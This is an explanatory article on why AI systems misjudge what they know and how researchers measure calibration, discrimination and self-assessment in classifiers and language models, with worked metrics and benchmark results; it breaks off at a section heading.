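# Self-knowledge and explanation in AI systems: why models misjudge what they know and struggle to give their real reasons

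## Knowing one's limits and giving reasons: the two problems

Research on self-knowledge and explanation in artificial intelligence (AI) addresses two problems. The first is whether an AI system can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The second is whether anyone, including the system itself, can find out what a decision was based on and explain it in terms that people use. Most of the recent work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of the clearest cases are older and concern classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories.

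Davey's *Explainable AI* (2017) reports an example of both problems from the computer scientist Dan Weld. Suppose that developers train a classifier to recognise dogs, but every dog in the training pictures is brown or black. Given a picture of a white dog, the classifier may output "not a dog" with a confidence close to 1, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. The output doesn't flag the picture as unusual, and the developers didn't build the classifier to report which features of the picture produced the answer.

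Weld called such a case an "unknown unknown". With a known unknown, the system's confidence is low, and developers can program it to hand the case to a person. With an unknown unknown, the system is wrong but its confidence is high, so it doesn't hand the case over. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) defines an unknown unknown as an input that the classifier labels incorrectly with confidence above a chosen threshold. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) uses the phrase more broadly, for the aspects of the world that a system's models leave out. The two uses are linked because such omissions cause confident mistakes, as the lack of white dogs in the training pictures did here.

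The exact definition has a complication, though, because a single confident mistake does not show that the confidence was too high. If a classifier gives ten answers a confidence of 0.9 and one of them is wrong, its confidence was about right, yet that wrong answer may well pass the threshold. The white dog mistake does show overconfidence because it repeats. A classifier that has learned to go by colour will get nearly every white dog wrong, with high confidence each time.

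Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, had already tried a version of this on real pictures. They split 25,000 images of cats and dogs into two halves, one for training and one for testing, then restricted the training half to black dogs and cats of any colour but black. A classifier could separate these two groups perfectly by colour alone. They then looked for mistakes among the test pictures that the classifier had labelled "cat" with a confidence above 0.65, a low threshold for a choice between two animals. The mistakes fell into groups that a person would easily recognise, such as white chihuahuas and brown dogs.

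The verdict on the white dog lacked both a lower confidence, which would have served as a warning, and a reason, such as "the fur is the wrong colour". In *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal say a good explanation should let a person see which factors caused the system's action and predict how a different situation would have changed it. Here, a person should be able to predict that the same dog with black fur would have passed.

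A user who gets only the warning will look at this picture again but won't know that every other white dog is at risk too. With only the reason, the user could work out that white dogs are at risk, but would have to think of white dogs unprompted. *Explanatory Dialogs* (Bansal, 2018) accordingly treats finding the confident mistakes and explaining them as separate research tasks. Weld puts the tasks in sequence, saying that once people have found an unknown unknown, they will want to "know WHY the learner made those mistakes, and why it was so confident".

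Vision-language models, far more capable systems that answer questions about pictures, make a related mistake. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five leading models pictures of familiar animals with an extra leg and asked how many legs each animal had. The models answered every question correctly on unaltered pictures of familiar subjects, but were right only 2.5% of the time on mammals with an added leg, such as five-legged dogs. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in newer models on a different set of pictures. They paired 554 ordinary pictures with altered copies, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 97.5% on the altered ones. Most of these runs had step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching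 it on in four of the models raised their accuracy on the altered pictures by only about four percentage points.

Neither team measured the models' confidence, so the results show the mistake but only suggest overconfidence. They are more direct evidence of what the models based their answers on. When a model answers "four" for an ordinary dog, it may have counted the legs or recalled that dogs have four, and the answer is the same either way. Only an altered picture, where counting and recall give different answers, can distinguish the two. In the *CounterCount* tests, 77% of the wrong answers on altered pictures were the usual number for that animal or object, which suggests recall.

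### How a language model produces a sentence

The same two problems are harder with language models, because they can also talk about themselves. To judge how far to trust these self-descriptions, one needs to know roughly how a model produces text.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the numbers for a token in the light of the tokens before it, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". Researchers call these intermediate numbers the model's activations. From the activations at the last token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

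$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning* gives the example "The cat sat on the", where plausible next tokens are "mat", "floor" and "chair". If these were the only tokens in the vocabulary and their scores were 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

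Developers first pre-train the model by running it over an enormous quantity of text and adjusting its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that this prediction task demands a lot. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs the procedure for multiplication, and to continue a story about two colleagues competing for the same job, it has to keep track of what each of them wants.

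A base model is still awkward to talk to. The University of New Mexico has published a comparison of how the base and finished versions of Ministral-3-8B respond to the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" The base version just continues the text, since nothing indicates that the message is part of a conversation.

In post-training, developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant, either as examples or for scoring, and adjust the model's parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful or inaccurate ones less probable. *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore calls it incomplete to describe today's models as predicting the most likely next word. Their probabilities reflect what developers rewarded as well as what the training text contained. But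 the model still generates text one token at a time, converting activations to scores and scores to probabilities.

A model produces sentences about itself by this same process. Marks and colleagues give several examples. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". OpenAI's o3 has sometimes reported running code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model in charge of a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. These are natural things for a person to write, and people wrote most of the training text.

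Some of what a model writes about itself can be true. The model produces these statements the same way it produces "Berlin is the capital of Germany", which is right because a great deal of the training text supports it. But the training text contains very little about how this particular model arrives at its answers, since people wrote most of it before the model existed. Post-training can supply some facts, such as the model's name and maker. The activations behind an answer may also shape a later sentence about that answer. That sentence might then be informative, but its fluency is not evidence of whether it is.

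### What "know" means in the experiments

Philosophers dispute what knowledge is and whether a machine can have any. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out five rival definitions and reports a survey in which philosophers and computer scientists preferred different ones. Experimenters mostly settle for a measurable definition, under which a model knows a fact if it answers questions about that fact correctly and reliably.

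In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) turned 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia into questions and asked five language models each question eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. They classed a fact as known to a model if at least 75% of its answers were right (six out of eight), weak if at least 25% were right, and unknown below that, so one lucky answer in eight was not enough to count as even weak knowledge.

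The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and Aijaz and colleagues collected fresh answers to check how much the labels depend on chance. The label "unknown" stayed the same 98.9% of the time, but "weak" did so only 59.6% of the time. A finding that a model does not know something is therefore fairly reliable, but whether a fact belongs in the middle band depends a good deal on which eight answers the model happened to give.

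Rewording a prompt, like repeating it, tests a model's reliability, and it can reveal inconsistencies that any number of repetitions would miss. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg.

Knowing, in this sense, means answering correctly, which is different from knowing one's limits. A model that knows very few facts about Arab culture may still have suitably low confidence about the rest, while a model that knows many may be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

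### Why solving one problem leaves the other

A system can be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, without giving any reasons for its answers. Developers have standard ways to repair a classifier's confidence after training, and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several. One is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a single constant before softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier reports a confidence of 0.95 when its two scores differ by 3, but such answers are right only 73% of the time. Dividing the scores by 3 lowers the reported confidence to 0.73, which makes the classifier calibrated for answers of this kind.

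But the higher of the two scores is still the higher, so every verdict stays as it was, and so does every step of the computation that led up to the scores. If nobody could tell before whether the classifier goes by the ears or by the fur, nobody can tell now. (The repair also reaches only as far as the pictures the developers used for it. If those include no white dogs, the confidence on white dogs may be as bad as ever.)

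Science already relies on systems that people trust but cannot follow. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, has made more than 200 million predictions, and a high proportion of those that researchers could check against data were very accurate. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it fair to say that this record justifies belief in the next prediction. But the record doesn't explain why the model predicts one shape rather than another, and Beisbart notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI systems give the outputs they do.

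The earlier training set of black dogs and cats of other colours can also illustrate the opposite case. From it, the learning algorithm could produce a decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a label. This tree needs only one question. If the animal is black, it answers "dog"; if not, it answers "cat". The rule fully passes Weld and Bansal's preferred test of readability, which is whether a person can predict how a change to one feature will change the output.

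A decision tree commonly sets its confidence in a label to the share of training examples on the same path that had that label. Every animal in the training set that was not black was a cat, so the tree labels a white dog "cat" with a confidence of 1. The trees that Lakkaraju and colleagues trained were less tidy because they worked on small patches of each image instead of a ready-made "colour" feature, but they also made confident mistakes of this kind.

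Being able to read the rule helps people who know more about dogs than the training pictures show. Anyone who has seen a white dog will immediately object to the rule, but someone who had seen only those pictures would have no reason to doubt it or its confidence.

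## Calibration: does confidence match accuracy?

Since one confident mistake doesn't show that a system's confidence is too high, researchers collect many answers and compare the confidence with the results. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, 80% are right, and likewise for every other value. In symbols, with $c$ for the confidence,

$$P(\text{right} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

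A model seldom gives exactly the same confidence often enough to check this value by value, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as all those with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

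The result depends somewhat on the bin boundaries. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, set them so that each bin holds the same number of answers, because fixed-width bins can be almost empty.

A model's confidence can have no calibration error and still be useless for finding the model's mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

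| Model | Confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 on all 100 | 70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 on 60, 0.4 on 40 | 54 and 16 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.95 on all 100 | 70 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B is much more useful to someone with time to double-check 40 answers. Checking B's 40 low-confidence answers catches 24 of its 30 mistakes. Model A's confidence doesn't indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong, so checking 40 of its answers at random would catch only about 12.

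The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Each of A's 70 right answers contributes (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and each of its 30 wrong ones 0.7² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. For B the sum is 54 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 16 × 0.36 + 24 × 0.16 = 15, or 0.15 per answer. Model C scores 0.27, which is A's 0.21 plus the square of C's 0.25 calibration gap. As Kissling and colleagues point out, a model that always says 50% and is right half the time has no calibration error either, but its Brier score is 0.25. Any model can score 0.25 by saying 50% every time, so that score is a useful benchmark.

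Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, the two are tied in 708, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in the remaining 96. The AUROC is therefore (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or 0.79. Every pair is a tie in models A and C, so both score 0.50, the same as guessing.

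The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Subtracting 0.25 from every confidence that C reports turns it into A, which is perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC stays at 0.50. Temperature scaling in the cat-or-dog case also leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. Adjustments like these can often fix poor calibration easily, but fixing poor discrimination would require information that the confidence doesn't contain.

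### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A classifier outputs its confidence along with its label. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, which only sometimes represents its confidence in an answer. If a multiple-choice question asks for the letter A, B, C or D, the letter's probability can serve as the confidence. With open questions, the probability splits across many wordings of the same answer. A model might give 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.15 to "The capital of France is Paris". The most probable wording then has a probability of only 0.5, although the three wordings add up to 0.95 for Paris.

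Kissling and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the possible answers in advance. They write one statement per candidate, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", compute the probability of each whole sentence, and apply softmax to the results. Most of their models were overconfident by this measure. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, had a calibration error of 0.193. They then repeated the test with five rewordings of each statement and averaged the confidence in the chosen answer, counting zero for any rewording that led to a different answer. If four of the five wordings gave Afghanistan, each at 0.9, the confidence dropped to 0.72. This method reduced Gemma's error to 0.053. Token probabilities from a single wording therefore miss doubt that shows up only when the wording changes, as with the model that answered Berlin to one phrasing and Hamburg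 to another.

Researchers can also put the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how far the answers agree. The answers first have to be grouped by meaning, or "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, with a language model as the judge. They then computed the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread:

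$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of probability in group $k$. If ten samples all mean Paris, the semantic entropy is 0, even if their wording varies. If seven mean Paris, two Rome and one Berlin, it is 0.80. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for identifying wrong answers, against 0.69 for entropy calculated without regard to meaning. Entropy can exceed 1, so researchers who want a confidence between 0 and 1 use the share of samples in the largest group, which is 0.7 in the second example. Both measures take much more computation than a single answer, since every question needs ten or more samples.

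The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to add a percentage to its answer. This works even with commercial models whose token probabilities outsiders can't see. But the model generates the percentage as it does any other text, so it may not match the probabilities behind the answer. Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Kissling and colleagues tested a related ability by adding words such as "possibly" and "certainly" to their statements. The smaller models' probabilities hardly changed in response to the expressions of doubt, while the larger models' probabilities had begun to reflect them.

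Finally, researchers with access to a model's activations can train a probe. They run the model on several thousand questions with known answers, record the activations, and fit a small classifier to predict from them whether each answer was right. A probe needs only one pass through the model and may pick up information that doesn't appear in the model's text. But if the geography questions in its training set were easy and the chemistry questions hard, the probe may do well by recognising chemistry, and then fail on a set where chemistry is easy. In the comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, a method of this type had an average AUROC of 0.69, well below semantic entropy.

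All four methods have trouble detecting a mistake that the model makes every time. Suppose that most of the training text about some battle gives the wrong year. The model will give that year a high token probability, repeat it in all fifty samples, and probably state a high percentage if asked how confident it is. The semantic entropy of its answers will be 0, just as it would be for a well-known fact. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues limit their method to errors that vary from one sample to the next. A probe is somewhat more promising because it learns from correct answers supplied by people, but it can work only if the model's activations differ between learned falsehoods and learned truths, and they may not differ if the model learned both in the same way.

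Confident mistakes are compatible with good calibration, since about one in twenty answers given at a confidence of 0.95 is expected to be wrong. Calibration describes the whole set of answers, so users can't use it to identify which ones are wrong.

### Why text prediction can produce calibration

Early evidence on language models was encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models from Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities of the answer letters were well calibrated, more so in larger models, provided that the questions came in a suitable format. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. The team also had the model write an answer to an open question and then judge whether that answer was true or false. The probability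 it gave to "true" was a useful confidence too. (They went on to train models to predict success before answering, which is a different task.)

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared one model before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The base model's confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error rose to 0.074. Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar miscalibration in their own post-trained models, though a single temperature adjustment corrected most of it.

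These results concerned single tokens, mostly letters. It was much less clear why a model should be calibrated about the meaning of a free-form answer, since nobody had trained it to be. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample the model repeatedly on each question and group the answers that have the same meaning. They measure confidence as the share of answers in the largest group, and count the question as right if that group matches the correct answer.

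Their argument starts from the loss, the quantity that pre-training reduces. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose that on a large set of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer, counting all wordings together, but the favourite is right only 60% of the time. If $q$ is the probability on the favourite and $a$ its accuracy, then the part of the average loss that depends on $q$ is

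$$L(q) = -a \ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

With $a = 0.6$, this comes to 0.696 at $q = 0.7$ and 0.673 at $q = 0.6$, its lowest point. The model could therefore reduce its loss by being slightly less confident on all these questions, without learning anything new. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training should already make such an easy improvement.

But a language model can only make this change one token at a time. To make Paris a less likely answer, it has to adjust the probabilities of "Paris", "It's" and "The" as possible first words. It can do that correctly only if its activations contain, before the first word, an estimate of how likely it is to give Paris as its answer, in any wording. This estimate is a prediction of the model's own behaviour, so it doesn't require knowing what the capital of France is.

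Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of the kind just described would reduce its loss. They also prove that the adjustments take little extra computation if the model can estimate its own distribution of answers at each point. But they assume, rather than prove, that pre-training finds all the easily learned adjustments, and they support this by citing a proof of a weaker claim.

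The experiments support the theory overall. The team ran over 650 evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers per question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered straight away, whether in a word or a full sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. This differs from what Kadavath and colleagues found, possibly because small models struggle with lettered options, which the newer tests didn't use.

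A further experiment tested whether calibration depends on a model being able to anticipate its own answer. The team added a small set of parameters to base models from the Qwen2.5 family and trained those parameters to output the model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The models that learned this easily were better calibrated.

### What post-training and reasoning change

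The theory covers training that minimises the loss on text. Much of post-training works differently, by rewarding replies that people or automatic checkers prefer. Suppose a model is torn between two answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with 40%. Text prediction favours keeping the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. If the reward depends only on being right, the model does best by giving the first answer every time. It is then right 60% of the time with perfect agreement among its samples, so its confidence is 1. (Developers can add a reward for calibration as well, which changes this calculation.)

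Many of the post-trained models in the experiments were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, a version trained further on example dialogues, and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The version trained further only on examples was still fairly well calibrated, but the one also trained on preferences was not. Training on examples uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, so the switch to preferences or rewards, rather than post-training in general, seems to cause the miscalibration.

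Step-by-step reasoning harms calibration for a different reason. A model usually can't anticipate the result of a long calculation before it begins, so the theory's condition isn't met. Base models that were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered at once became underconfident when they reasoned first. On grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest majority of them, or less. If 30 samples reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the confidence is 0.6 for an answer that is nearly certain to be correct. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on these problems, but they were overconfident on competition-level ones.

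Today's assistants have gone through reward-based training, and most reason before answering hard questions. The theory removes the main reason to expect such models to be well calibrated, but it doesn't imply that they are badly calibrated, so researchers have to measure each one.

### How recent models score

The most widely quoted calibration figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of academic subjects that Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety. Each model answers a question and states its confidence. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) measures calibration error by squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averaging them and taking the square root, so large gaps count for more. At the exam's release, the models got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80 percentage points.

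The table below shows some of Scale AI's figures for 18 February 2026, as given in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. For comparison, the last column adds the approximate error of a model with the same accuracy that always claimed to be 100% certain.

| Model (18 February 2026) | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
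| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 92 |

Calibration errors fell as accuracy rose, but much of that fall would have happened without any gain in self-knowledge, because a model that always claims certainty lowers its error whenever it gets more answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best accuracy, but its error of 50 was close to the 54 it would have had by always claiming certainty. The errors of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro were further from what constant certainty would have given them, which suggests that their stated confidence did respond to difficulty, but far too little.

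The way Scale AI built the exam also makes models look worse calibrated than they would on ordinary questions. An exact-answer question qualified for review only if several leading models of the time got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 right. If only the 20 wrong answers are kept, its measured calibration error will be 0.8. Newer models weren't used in the selection, but they may well share some of the older models' misconceptions. Mistakes in the answer key also make calibration look worse, because a confident right answer is then marked wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

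These models are no longer the strongest. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports that by 1 September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had answered 59.1% of the exam correctly. At that accuracy, even a model that was always certain would have a calibration error of only about 41 percentage points.

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) used less extreme questions and also reported discrimination. In results from October 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles, then stated how likely each answer was to be right. Claude's calibration error was lower than GPT-5.4's on trivia (0.077 versus 0.194) but higher on logic puzzles (0.472 versus 0.286). In three of the six combinations of model and subject, the Brier score was worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always saying 50%.

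GPT-5.4 was worse calibrated on mathematics than on trivia, with a calibration error of 0.315 against 0.194, but it discriminated better between right and wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.751 against 0.606. Its stated confidence was therefore less accurate on mathematics but more useful for deciding which answers to check. Kale also translated the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, and found calibration much the same. Calibration was considerably worse on 201 new questions about local events reported in the Marathi press, which suggests that unfamiliar facts harm calibration more than an unfamiliar language does.

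Other benchmarks measure whether a model declines to answer when it should, rather than using its stated confidence. AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering adds $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, so answering raises the expected score whenever $p$ is above 0.5. A high score therefore requires both a lot of knowledge and a fair sense of which answers are more likely wrong than right.

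When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* on 16 November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra led on the original questions with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. A revision in October removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, leads the revised benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67 and 79% of its answers right.

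A model can raise its score on this scale just by knowing more. Fable 5.2's score of 67 with 79% right implies that it got about 12% wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right, a share Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. On 1 September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%) but also attempted more of the questions it didn't get right (72.6% compared with 63.6%). The two changes cancelled out, and the overall score stayed level. Anthropic found the same pattern in its tests of the closely related Mythos 5.1, which declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

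Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, named Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the revised questions, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

### What users think the models know

A model's good calibration helps users only if they can tell how confident the model is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured how well people can tell. About 300 people saw 40 questions apiece, each with an answer and an explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the team computed from token probabilities.

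The team measured two gaps between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matched the answers' accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps were large when people read the models' usual explanations. People overestimated the models' accuracy and told right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, while the models' token probabilities separated them considerably better.

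The explanations themselves were part of the cause. In a second experiment, the team varied their length and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate or help people spot the wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When the team matched these phrases to the model's internal confidence, so that doubtful answers came with doubtful wording, both gaps narrowed. The models in this study are old by now, but the remedy doesn't require a model to know more, though its internal confidence must be informative. If a model repeats the same wrong year every time, the user would still see "I am sure" with the answer.

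## Self-assessment: can a model tell in advance what it knows?

Self-assessment comes before there is any answer to have confidence in. Given only a question, the model judges whether it could answer correctly. A system needs this judgement to decide whether to answer, search the web or pass the question to a stronger model. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to make such predictions, but researchers can also simply ask. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, use the prompt "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compare the probabilities of the two replies:

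$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

The team treats a $J$ above 0.5 as the model's claim that it knows the answer, and any other value as a claim that it doesn't. They then have the model answer the question and check its answer.

A model can misjudge what it knows by claiming to know an answer it would get wrong (overclaiming) or denying that it knows one it would get right (underclaiming). Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, did both. It could correctly answer 53 out of every 100 trivia questions, but denied knowing the answer to roughly 11 of those. It also claimed to know the answer to roughly 24 of the 47 it got wrong.

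Judging from the question alone is much harder than judging finished work. Fu and colleagues trained a version of this model to judge itself, then tested whether it could tell which of 440 mathematics problems it could solve as it saw more and more of its own working. From the question alone, its AUROC was 0.60, not far above guessing. This rose to 0.67 with half of the working and 0.91 with all of it. A model's confidence in its finished answers may therefore be informative even if the model is poor at predicting which questions it can answer.

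### The human feeling of knowing

Psychologists have studied the same judgement in people since the 1960s. In 1965 Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't recall an answer, he asked whether they would recognise it, then showed them several options. People picked the right one more often when they had felt that they knew it, so this "feeling of knowing" carried some information about memories they couldn't recall.

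Asher Koriat argued in 1993 that when people feel they know an answer they haven't yet retrieved, they are inferring this from cues, such as how much comes to mind and how strongly, rather than checking directly whether the answer is in their memory. Someone asked for the capital of Turkey may feel sure of knowing it because Istanbul, the Bosphorus and the Grand Bazaar come to mind, though the answer is Ankara. A year earlier, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had pointed to a simpler cue, familiarity with the words of the question.

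If Koriat is right, people should overestimate their knowledge of familiar subjects they know little about, and underestimate it when they happen to know something about a subject that seems obscure.

### Familiar names and invented facts

Language models have a cue of this kind for names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this cue in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

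The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, whether the name belonged to a player or a song. One known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and an unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

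To test whether the model uses these features, the team altered them. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma chat model decline nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

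The unknown-name feature also interfered with the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a name, so it affects recall as well as the decision to decline. Ferrando and colleagues found both features in the base model, before any training in declining questions. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the model to use an existing signal to decide when to decline.

Researchers who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, found a similar mechanism. In a conversation between a user and the assistant, features that represent "can't answer the question" are active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them. For example, when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name switches off the "can't answer" features, and separate pathways supply "basketball". If the name is unfamiliar, the "can't answer" features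 stay active and the model declines to answer.

The mechanism goes wrong when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a real and well-known one that other people had written. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default, but that did not supply the title of anything he wrote. The model still had to produce a next token, and the result was a plausible title with the wrong author. This is the overclaiming that Koriat's theory predicts for people. (The tracing covers selected prompts on which the method worked, so it doesn't show how often false answers arise in this way.)

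Fu and colleagues tested other cues by putting short texts in front of 1,460 trivia questions. They used the Qwen model they had trained to judge itself, and removed any text that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average $J$ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41 |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42 |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48 |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51 |
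| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 40 |

Related words raised $J$ a little, which was justified because they also helped the model answer. But a few unrelated words made the model deny most of its knowledge, even though its answers were no less accurate. Incorrect sentences on the right subject raised $J$ more than correct ones did.

The model's judgement also rose with the consistency of its answers. On 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, average $J$ was 0.41 where the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 where they were nearly always the same. The team did not run these tests on the original model, so the training may have created the sensitivity to cues. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found the same reliance on consistency in ten other models trained to predict their own accuracy, when the questions were unlike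 those in the training set.

### Learning facts without updating the judgement

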